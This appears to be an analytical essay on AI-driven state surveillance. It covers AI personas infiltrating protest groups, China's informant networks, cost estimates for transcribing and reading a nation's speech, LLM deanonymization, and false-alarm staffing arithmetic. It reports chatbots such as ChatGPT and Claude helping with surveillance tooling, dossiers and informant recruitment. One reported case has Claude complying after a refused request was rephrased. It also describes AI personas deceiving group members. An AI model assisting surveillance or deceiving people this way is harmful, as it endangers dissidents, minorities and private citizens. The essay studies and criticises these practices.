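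Spyware can break into a phone and switch on its microphone, but it depends on flaws that the phone's maker will fix once it finds them. Each use risks exposing those flaws, so an agency has good reason to use spyware only on selected targets. Police can also seize a phone and copy its contents. Since *Riley v. California* (2014), US police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, although border officers have wider powers.

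A copied phone may hold ten years of messages and photographs, and a language model could read all of it. These records come closer than any camera footage to what an old friend knows about someone. But officers have to target people one at a time, as they do when bugging flats.

### AI personas

An AI persona is an online account that a language model runs under an invented identity. The operator gives it a name, a home town and opinions, and lets it post for weeks or months until it has a believable history. The persona then asks to join a group, where it can chat with the members, ask follow-up questions and pass what they write to the operator. It could also steer the group by suggesting a date for a protest, spreading a rumour or accusing a genuine member of being an informant.

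A persona needs none of the vetting, persuasion and regular meetings that each Stasi informant required. Preparing one takes months of posting but little staff time, and an agency can prepare many at once.

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of such accounts, officially to watch for foreign interference in politics. The personas appear to live in different US cities. They get into Signal and Telegram groups organising protests against immigration raids, and note meeting places, times and unguarded remarks. Software then links the usernames to real people. Ball calls this "a near-future hypothetical" but says that all the technology already exists.

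In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that local police forces near the Mexican border were paying the company Massive Blue for AI personas, including a made-up college protester. Pinal County in Arizona had a contract worth $360,000. The reporters knew of no resulting arrests as of the previous summer. The leaked ICE list also includes tools for staying anonymous online and approaching people undercover, but these may only hide a human officer's identity.

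Whether personas can win trust depends on the group. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,000 comments over several months in a Reddit debate forum. The other members did not know the accounts were run by AI, and the accounts repeatedly persuaded people to change their minds. But anybody can join that forum, and its members expect to argue with strangers. A circle of friends, or a local group that meets in person, would eventually wonder why a newcomer never turned up. Personas are therefore most useful against large, loosely organised groups that recruit online.

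Programs posing as members might also affect groups they never join. In WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that people who know there are many informants around them trust each other less, which makes protests hard to organise. People who suspect that any new member may be a program could become just as wary, even if the state runs very few.

### Where the state's reach ends

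End-to-end encryption means that only the sending and receiving devices can read a message, so a court order to the company that carries it produces at most a record of who wrote to whom and when. To read the messages, the state needs one of the devices or a member of the group. Encryption therefore prevents the kind of mass interception that Department M practised on letters, but it makes an informant inside the group more valuable. This is why the personas in Ball's scenario join groups rather than intercept their messages.

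A conversation away from any device leaves no record of the words to collect later. Location data may show that two people met, and a camera may show them walking together, but to learn what they said, the state still needs someone who was there.

Some data exists that the state cannot easily obtain. A company can contest an order in court, and it cannot hand over what it does not store. In 2023 Google announced that it would move users' location histories from its servers to their phones, which leaves it with much less to give the police. If the data is in another country, the state usually has to ask that country's government or a company that has little reason to fear a foreign state. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that the Chinese government finds it much harder to watch threats abroad, where it lacks the organisation and leverage it has at home.

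In China, courts and companies place far fewer limits on the police. If sensors and data could replace informants, China should be among the first places where they did.

### China's human informants

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that it has not happened. China Leadership Monitor reports his estimate of 9.8 to 15.4 million *xinxiyuan*, the most common kind of informant, which leaves out informants whom the police run themselves. The professional service is small by comparison. Kuo gives Pei's figure of about 100,000 agents for the main domestic security agency, or one for every 14,000 inhabitants, while the Stasi had one full-time employee for about every 175. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese figure excludes the Ministry of State Security, a separate agency.

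Pei told WBUR that the police like to recruit taxi drivers, delivery workers, street cleaners and caretakers, because they see who comes and goes. Local party organisations recruit a wider range of people, including students who report on their professors and neighbours who report on dissidents. Some informants hope for party membership or a place at graduate school. Others, such as taxi drivers who need the police to renew their licences, are afraid to refuse.

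Local reports show an average of 0.4 pieces of information per *xinxiyuan*, and Pei infers from this that about 60 percent are inactive. The true share may be higher, since some informants presumably supply more than one. Only about 3 percent of the information concerns "enemies" such as known dissidents or banned religious groups. Another 20 to 30 percent is about how people react to policies, leaders and events, and the rest is about social conditions such as unemployment and house prices.

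If there are 15 million *xinxiyuan*, these averages imply about six million reports, of which 180,000 concern enemies. Pei does not say what period the averages cover, but even if it is a single year, those 180,000 reports amount to one for every 40 to 70 people on the government's two main watch lists. Most of this network therefore works more like a very large opinion survey than like the Stasi's infiltration of opposition circles.

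Pei gives several reasons why the system relies on people. China was poor when the Communist Party built it, and in the 1980s local police had no cameras to photograph crime scenes. The party has members almost everywhere and can press people into service without paying them. It also spreads surveillance over many organisations, because a single powerful secret police force might turn against the party's leaders. Finally, Pei considers the technology limited because it mainly observes what people do in public. The equipment is also expensive and needs constant cleaning, repair and upgrading, and local governments that are short of money pay for most of this.

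Only the last of these reasons is about what machines can do. The others would lead the party to keep its informants even if sensors worked just as well, so the network's size does not prove that technology has failed to replace informants.

In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Weber responds directly to Pei. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Weber argues that recent language models allow police to search hundreds of thousands of them for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Command centres also give the leadership information that local officials could not embellish, which weakens the case for having many rival human sources. The system is still incomplete, however, and reports from Tibet have to pass through layers of officials. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, adds that China uses language models to monitor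 public opinion in ethnic minority languages, which would otherwise require people who speak them.

Weber nevertheless agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and that robots do not yet check on people in person. Several of Weber's strongest examples are predictions or explicit hypotheticals in which AI agents punish protesters with hardly any human involvement.

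The protests of November 2022 against China's COVID lockdowns tested both the informants and the technology. According to Pei, the protesters were not on the watch lists, and the authorities did not expect the protests. Many protesters wore masks against face recognition but brought their phones. The police relied mostly on location data to find out who had been there, visited them in person, and crushed the protests within 48 hours.

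Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling overnight to Kaifeng. Weber writes that the authorities had been able to watch the rides for weeks on cameras and drones but were still shocked by their popularity. Officials abruptly banned the rides once cyclists clogged the highway. More sensors would hardly have helped, because the officials could already see the cyclists but had misjudged what would happen next.

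The work that makes up about 97 percent of *xinxiyuan* reports is probably the easiest to automate, since people complain about jobs and house prices online as well as to their neighbours. They may be less frank online if they know the state is reading, which is why the Stasi wanted informants at family parties. Infiltrators are harder to replace. In the one province whose police records Pei could use for this, about 10 percent of police-run informants worked inside suspected criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. The national number of such informants is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has fallen as the number of cameras has grown.

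## What machines can read, and what it costs

A recording is of little use until somebody works out what the speakers said. The Stasi's staff did this with headphones and typewriters, but there were too few of them. Software can now do the same work in a series of steps, each of which can lose or change information.

### One telephone call

Suppose the police record a ten-minute call between a nurse called Katrin and her brother Jens, who are going to redecorate their mother's flat. Katrin says that Uncle Willi is lending them his van on Friday and that Jens should bring the paint. "And leave your phone at home," she adds. "You ruined the last one."

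Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, labels the speakers and notes the time of each sentence. Where the line is bad, it fills in the most likely words, so Willi may become Billy. If the siblings speak a language the police don't, a language model translates the transcript.

The model then summarises the call in a sentence or two. It also fills in a form with names, family ties, places, dates and claims, for example that Willi will lend the van. Engineers call filling in the form extraction. A computer can compare millions of these forms far more easily than millions of conversations.

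Next, the program links the form to other records. The phone numbers lead to the siblings' full names and addresses. The population register may list an uncle called Wilhelm, the vehicle register has his van, and number-plate cameras will record where the van goes on Friday. If there are two uncles called Wilhelm, the program may pick the wrong one and add all later information to his file.

Finally, the program stores everything in a searchable file. It usually adds an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words, so a search for "home improvement" can find this call although neither speaker used the phrase.

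The worst mistake here might be an omission. Suppose the model writes, "Katrin asks Jens to bring paint on Friday and to leave his phone at home." Every word is accurate, but the summary leaves out the ruined phone, so the siblings seem to be planning to paint slogans somewhere and avoid location tracking. An officer who plays the recording will notice the mistake within a minute, but one who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect it.

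### What keyword search missed

A keyword search for "protest" would miss this call, as well as a call between two real organisers who spoke only of "the thing on Friday". A search for "paint" would find calls about the organisers' banners, but also calls from decorators across the country. Older programs could sort texts by topic, but only after someone had labelled many examples for each topic and language.

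With a language model, an officer can ask a question such as "Who is arranging transport to Friday's march?" The system turns the question into an embedding, finds the few hundred passages closest to it, and gives them to the model to read. The model can use context, such as mentions of a van, a date and a request to leave phones behind. It can also combine remarks from different calls. If one caller says that "the tall one" has the keys and another uses that nickname for her neighbour, the model can suggest that the neighbour has the keys. Schneier proposes working out a group's structure by tracing who passes whose instructions on to whom.

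*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the Texas Law Review, considers search engines of this kind in connection with Section 702, the US law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages Americans send to those foreigners, and special rules apply when an analyst searches it for an American. A program that summarises the whole collection in advance might bring up the same American without anyone typing a name.

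### The price of reading a country

If each of East Germany's 16 million inhabitants spoke 16,000 words a day and the state recorded them all, it would collect 256 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 17 million hours to get through them, so the state would need about 2.1 million people reading eight hours a day, weekends included.

Typists would have to transcribe the recordings before anyone could read them. At 150 words a minute, the recordings contain 28.4 million hours of speech. If an hour of speech takes five hours to type, the job needs 17.8 million typists, each working eight hours. That is more than East Germany's whole population, so the Stasi could not have done this with any budget.

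Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. English has about four tokens to every three words, so 256 billion words come to about 341 billion tokens. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, processing all the text would cost about $34,000 a day. There is also enough computing capacity. In October 2025 Google reported that it processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, over a hundred times what this task requires.

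But $34,000 pays only for reading. The model also has to write its summaries and forms, and other software has to turn the sound into text. The full cost is

cost per day = H × s + T × (a + r × b),

where H is the number of hours of speech, s the price of transcribing an hour, T the number of tokens in millions, a the price of reading a million tokens, b the price of writing a million, and r the length of what the model writes as a share of what it reads. The table assumes that r is one twentieth.

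| Work for one day | At lower prices | At higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing 28.4 million hours | $1,140,000 | $10,240,000 |
| Reading 341 billion tokens | $34,000 | $341,000 |
| Writing 17 billion tokens | $7,000 | $85,000 |
| Total | $1.18 million | $10.67 million |

The lower prices are $0.04 per hour of transcription, which some hosts of open-weight speech models charged in 2025, and Google's prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. The higher prices are $0.36 per hour of transcription, which OpenAI charged when it opened its Whisper speech-recognition service to developers in 2023, and $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, which Anthropic charged for Claude Haiku 4.5 in late 2025. Readers can substitute newer prices in the formula.

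Adding transcription raises the cost to about 35 times the original $34,000, even at the lower prices. The total is between $430 million and $3.9 billion a year, or $27 to $243 per inhabitant. Bostrom's estimate of $140 for his neck-worn tag falls within that per-person range. The higher total equals about $43,000 for each of the Stasi's 91,015 full-time staff, so a rich country could read everything its people say for roughly what it would pay the staff of a large secret police.

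Transcription accounts for about 96 percent of the cost in both columns, so the choice of language model makes little difference to the total. Even at the end-of-2025 prices of Claude Opus 4.5, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written, the language model would cost $2.1 million a day. Emails and chat messages need no transcription, so monitoring them is far cheaper than monitoring speech.

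The recordings could be much longer than the speech in them. If every phone uploaded 16 waking hours of sound with the silence left in, there would be 256 million hours to transcribe, nine times as many. Two phones on a table would also record the same conversation twice. Filtering out silence and duplicates would save a service more money than finding a cheaper language model.

The estimate leaves out microphones, data connections and the engineers needed to run the system. List prices are also only a rough guide, because an intelligence service would usually have to run the software on its own computers rather than send secret recordings to a commercial provider. The Stasi had to erase its tapes after a very short time, but storage would no longer be a problem. A day's speech, compressed as phone companies compress it, would take up about 205 terabytes, which would fit on about ten large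 hard drives.

No state has recordings of everything its people say, so the Leipzig branch's telephone tapping is a more realistic case. At the higher prices, software could transcribe and summarise the branch's estimated 45 hours of tape a day for about $17, while typing it all up would have taken about 40 more people.

### Following people and listening to them

The cost of following people fell in the same way some years earlier. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered police use of a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito argued that the difficulty and expense of long surveillance had once protected people's privacy, but he gave no figures.

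In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. They assumed that following someone unnoticed takes five agents at a time, so that one always has a clear path whichever way the target turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 |
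| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the car | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

Using a beeper saves only a little over half the cost of following a car with five other cars, because two agents still have to drive within range of the beeper. A GPS device needs agents only to fit and remove it, which takes four working hours in all. Over 28 days, following a car with five others costs about 770 times as much as using a GPS device.

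If following a target takes five officers at a time, the Stasi would have needed 21 full-time officers to follow one person around the clock. Its entire staff could then have followed only about 4,300 people, compared with 22,000 if one officer at a time were enough.

Bankston and Soltani used these figures to propose a legal test under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the court's decisions, since the justices had allowed beepers on public roads and objected to long-term GPS tracking.

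Their figures cover the cost of obtaining locations but not the cost of reviewing the data afterwards, which is where language models save money on recorded speech. By their reckoning, paying an agent to listen once to an hour of speech costs $50. At the prices used above, transcribing and summarising that hour costs between 4 and 38 cents, at least 130 times less. The authors wrote their test for location tracking but hoped it would be useful for other kinds of surveillance. On cost alone, automated listening would easily meet it.

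### How accurately machines read

Speech recognition works worst on dialects and languages for which developers have few recordings. In 2020 the computer scientist Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested the systems of five American companies on interviews with Black and white speakers. On average the systems got 35 percent of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. In 2024 Koenecke and others found that the transcription system Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of recordings. It did so particularly when there were long pauses, which are common in recordings from hidden microphones.

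Newer speech recognition systems make fewer mistakes and cover more languages. In November 2025 Meta released one for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of them. That is enough to show what a conversation is about, but one wrong character can turn one surname into another. Speech recognition is therefore more reliable for judging the mood of a town than for deciding whose file a remark belongs in.

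There is better evidence on linking anonymous accounts to real people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The study started with 338 members of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each member's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person.

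The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and otherwise mostly gave no answer, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could have needed hours. At that price, searching once for each person in a country of 16 million would cost $16 million to $64 million.

A larger experiment compared methods. It began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The method had four steps:

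1. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
2. A search by embeddings picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile.
3. A cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the program discarded matches below a chosen threshold.

The researchers then set the threshold so that 99 percent of the remaining matches were correct. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent of the owners. Embeddings alone found 4.4 percent, and the full method found 45.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model read the candidates, which a human investigator would otherwise do. The models used the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a lower cost.

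The models worked from summaries of people's posts, and in almost half the cases the summary kept enough detail for them to pick one person out of 89,000. The summaries could still have been wrong about what people meant, which was the mistake in the case of Katrin's phone.

The results depended heavily on how much people had written. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments on films into two sets and had the system match them. When the threshold was set so that 90 percent of matches were correct, the system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely, or about different things under different names, is still fairly hard to find.

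The number of candidates mattered less. When the researchers enlarged the pool of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of owners they identified, with 90 percent of matches correct, fell only from 68 to 55 percent. They extrapolate to about 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, which is far larger than any they tested.

Real anonymous accounts would probably be harder to identify. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and in the main experiments every profile had a match to find. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews in which scientists had described their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published these interviews after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong. With no answer key, the researchers had to judge the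 matches themselves.

### Building the system

A state also needs engineers to build such a system, and language models can do some of their work. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026. They ranged from camera networks and facial-recognition code to tracking down activists and planning disinformation. Half were plain, and half used tricks to get round the safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction.

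ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. For one plain request, it wrote a program that silently logged the messages in a Telegram group, extracted the names of people and places, and ranked the ten most influential members. It was most helpful with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as the design of a social credit system. It answered 80 percent of requests about camera networks and other infrastructure. It was least helpful with requests about disinformation and censorship, of which it answered 44 percent.

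The tricks made less difference than one might expect, perhaps because many of the plain requests looked like ordinary technical questions. A shop, an airport and a secret police force may all want software that recognises faces on several cameras. Hussain sent each request in a fresh session to the free version of ChatGPT, and chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the percentages do not measure how often the model helps with such requests in general. The answers were also scored on their content, and detailed instructions do not guarantee a working system.

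Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a single customer, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and calls, recognises voices across different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and tries to infer secret meetings.

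Lakana 360 can also write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, this component no longer requires a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, because the dossiers come from other language models running on the service's own computers.

### What intelligence services do with language models

Intelligence services seldom explain how they use AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, draws on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, mainly about the United Kingdom. The campaign group concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, and probably to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also lists translation, summaries and profiling as likely uses. Because the evidence is fragmentary, it shows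 what kinds of work agencies have probably automated but not how much of it.

New Zealand's intelligence watchdog, which has seen classified material, reviewed the use of AI by the country's two intelligence agencies. The public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), reports that the agencies use AI to speed up slow tasks, such as sorting large or disorganised collections of data before people analyse them. Neither agency relied on AI output for decisions. In the United States, the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks, according to *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials in both countries describe using AI for part of the reading, while analysts draw the conclusions.

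Israel's signals-intelligence service, Unit 8200, went further and built its own language model. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training it on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. A former military intelligence technologist who claimed to have overseen the project had revealed part of it in a public talk, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. Commercial developers lack such private calls and texts, and training on them is an obvious way to improve a model's grasp of a spoken dialect. Experts warned that such models make mistakes and can reinforce biases, and the unit has published no error rates.

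The unit also had plenty of material for a model to analyse. Its cloud archive let officers play back the calls of a much larger group of ordinary Palestinians than before, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes. Microsoft, which hosted the archive, cut off some of the unit's services in September 2025.

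The most detailed accounts of how language models are used come from the companies that run them, because they can see their customers' requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator in China used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, members of the Falun Gong religious movement and Taiwanese Christians. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages and filled in templates for recording scandals and other possible leverage over each person. Anthropic describes a religious-affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

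In another case, somebody probably working for the Chinese state wanted to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. Separate software copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude turned them into Chinese-language records and picked out people with money problems, doubts about the cause or relatives still in Xinjiang. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect to possible recruits and translated their replies as they arrived, for an operator who spoke no Arabic. Stasi officers did the same work when they investigated a candidate's character and looked for a motive to appeal to, but they had to share a language with the candidate.

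An Iranian organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts to watch. At 30 words per tweet, a person would need about 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to read them all. This is a modest saving for an organisation with seven departments. Automatically reading millions of telephone calls would save far more labour, but there is no evidence in this case that the organisation did that.

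Claude refused some requests, though not reliably. It declined to write a weekly report for a Chinese police operation on people who might cause unrest. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive interview or close monitoring.

Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them as especially notable, so they do not show how common such work is. The company can't see how other models are used, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when its safeguards hindered them (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Klein also said that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

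The figure of thousands of investigations a month measures output, and it is unclear how many of the dossiers anyone checked. If the office produced 3,000 a month and an analyst spent half an hour on each, checking them would take 1,500 hours a month, or about nine people working full time.

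## False alarms and the number of reviewers they require

A few analysts can check the dossiers on people an agency has already decided to investigate. A program that searches a whole population for suspects produces far more findings, and most of them will be wrong even if the program is very accurate.

### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical country has 16 million people, about the population of East Germany, and its police are looking for members of underground groups. One person in 10,000 belongs to such a group, or 1,600 people in total. A program analyses everyone's calls and messages. It flags 99 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

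The program therefore finds 1,584 members and misses 16. It also flags 159,984 of the 15,998,400 people who belong to no group. Slightly less than 1 percent of its 161,568 flags are correct.

This percentage is the precision of the flags. If b is the base rate (here 0.0001), d the detection rate (0.99) and f the false-positive rate (0.01), then

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test with these same rates. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people outnumber ill people by so much that most positive results are false. Many people would guess that 99 percent of such flags or positive results are correct, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

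Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than catching more members does. If the program found all 1,600 members, precision would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 percent. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, 9 percent of the flags would be correct. At one in 10,000, half would be correct, and at one in 100,000, about 91 percent. Axelsson came to the same conclusion about programs that look for break-ins in computer logs. In Axelsson's example, intruders cause about 20 of a million log entries a day. Even a program that catches all 20 must wrongly flag no more than one entry in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct.

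Terrorists are rarer still. If the police were looking for 16 people, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in The Noisy Channel, 2008). Extremist texts are less rare. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found that about one document in 2,000 was extremist in a sample of the text used to train language models. If the program in the example searched for such documents, only about 5 percent of its flags would be correct.

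A false-positive rate of 1 percent is optimistic for some language models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they would flag about 1,400 items as harmful. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless items and missed 19 percent of the harmful ones. False-positive rates among the general-purpose models ranged from 5.7 to 85 percent. A good model reading ordinary conversation should do better, because the test included some harmless items that were chosen for looking dangerous and left out the strongest models.

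*GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a model for filtering unsafe requests, reports that the model's false alarms came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts, while it tended to miss requests framed as elaborate fiction. Members of an underground group have good reason to avoid trigger words that people with nothing to hide use freely. A detection rate of 99 percent is therefore probably optimistic as well.

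More data about each person can also mean more false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person for 1,000 suspicious signs, such as having been near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each sign, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 particular signs is practically zero, but the system accepts any 15, so it flags about 226 innocent people per million. If it checked for 2,000 signs with the same threshold, it would flag about 83,500 per million. Raising the threshold to 23 or 24 would bring the number back down, but the system would then miss guilty people who matched only 15 or 20.

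### From flags to staff

The number of people needed to examine the flags is

reviewers = flags per year × hours per flag ÷ hours one reviewer works per year.

WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, applies the same principle to health workers, and businesses used it long before.

Suppose that a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and spends two hours on each review, enough to play the recordings, read the person's file and write down a decision. One pass through the population then requires 161,568 × 2 ÷ 1,600, or about 200 reviewers, which almost any government could afford.

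But a search in January cannot find a group that forms in March. If the program searches every week and makes new errors each time, it produces 8.4 million flags a year. The police would then need about 10,500 reviewers, who would spend 99 percent of their time on innocent people. That is nearly as many people as the Stasi had to run its informants, probably 12,000 to 13,000 case officers.

If the errors are independent from week to week, the program flags a new random 1 percent of innocent people each week, and over a year it flags 41 percent of them at least once. In practice some errors repeat. The program will keep flagging a decorator who talks about vans and paint every week. The police can tell it to ignore anyone a reviewer has cleared, but they then risk missing the decorator if he later joins a group.

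If errors are independent from week to week, waiting for a second flag can deal with them. Only one innocent person in 10,000 would be flagged two weeks in a row by chance, so about 200 reviewers would again be enough. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeated tests can reliably detect even a rare condition if their errors are independent. However, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that the same test on the same patient may repeat its mistake. Waiting also gives a group another week, and it misses members who give themselves away only once.

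EU countries already compare air passenger records automatically with police databases and lists of suspicious features. The screening's real accuracy is secret, but *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year even at 99.9 percent accuracy. EU law requires a person to check every match, and checking that many false positives at two hours each would take 625 full-time reviewers.

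Wernick and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and found that respondents would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7 percent for air travel. At that rate there would be about 73.5 million false alarms a year. Reviewing them would take about 92,000 people, slightly more than the Stasi's full-time staff.

### A second machine check

The police could have another program examine each flag before a person sees it. Suppose that this second check keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones. Each week it would pass on 1,426 correct flags and 1,600 false ones, raising precision from 1 to 47 percent. About 200 reviewers could handle the remaining flags. Nearly half of their work would concern members they had already found in earlier weeks, so the police might need closer to 100.

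The second check also makes the police miss more members. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) points out, for programs that look for security holes in websites, that a second check cannot recover anything the first one missed. The second check also discards some correct flags, so the two checks together miss 174 of the 1,600 members each week, compared with 16 for the first alone.

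Such a check is technically plausible. At the Chinese internet company Tencent, developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning from a program that looks for bugs in code. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 of these warnings, of which 328 were false. A method that combined language models with conventional code analysis removed 94 to 98 percent of the false ones, and no method they tested cost more than $0.12 per warning. In the police example, a check this good would leave work for 300 to 720 reviewers and cost about $1 million a year. But about a quarter of Tencent's warnings were correct before any filtering, and the model could look up the code, whereas a model that reads an intercepted call often cannot look up what the callers meant.

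### When both checks make the same mistake

The figure of 200 reviewers is based on the assumption that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If half of the first check's false alarms were instead so misleading that they always got past the second check, and the second check removed 99 percent of the rest, it would pass on about 82,000 flags a week. Less than 2 percent of those flags would be correct, and the police would need about 5,300 reviewers. Each additional percentage point of the first check's false alarms that gets past the second adds about 100 reviewers.

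Two language models may make the same mistakes because they read the same material. If the second model reads only the summary of Katrin's call to her brother, which left out the ruined phone, it will probably find the call as suspicious as the first did.

Models also react to similar cues. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that under one of its criteria, false alarms far outnumbered missed harmful items for every model tested, apparently because the models overreacted to superficial features of the text. The models came from different companies, but companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so using a model from another company does not guarantee a different judgement.

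Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

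*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Kohli calculated that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. Question difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

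Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

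Correlations like these can be converted into staff. Medical and veterinary researchers have long had to combine tests that tend to err on the same patients. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the general formula. If both checks have false-positive rate f and their errors on innocent people have correlation r, the share of false alarms that gets past the second check is

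f + r × (1 − f).

The table applies this to the weekly passes, with f at 1 percent.

| Correlation of errors | Source of the figure | False alarms that pass both checks | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1% | 200 |
| 0.07 | A leading model paired with a small open-weight one | 8% | 900 |
| 0.21 | Ten judges based on five small open-weight models | 22% | 2,400 |
| 0.50 | The example above | 50.5% | 5,300 |
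| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 56% | 6,000 |

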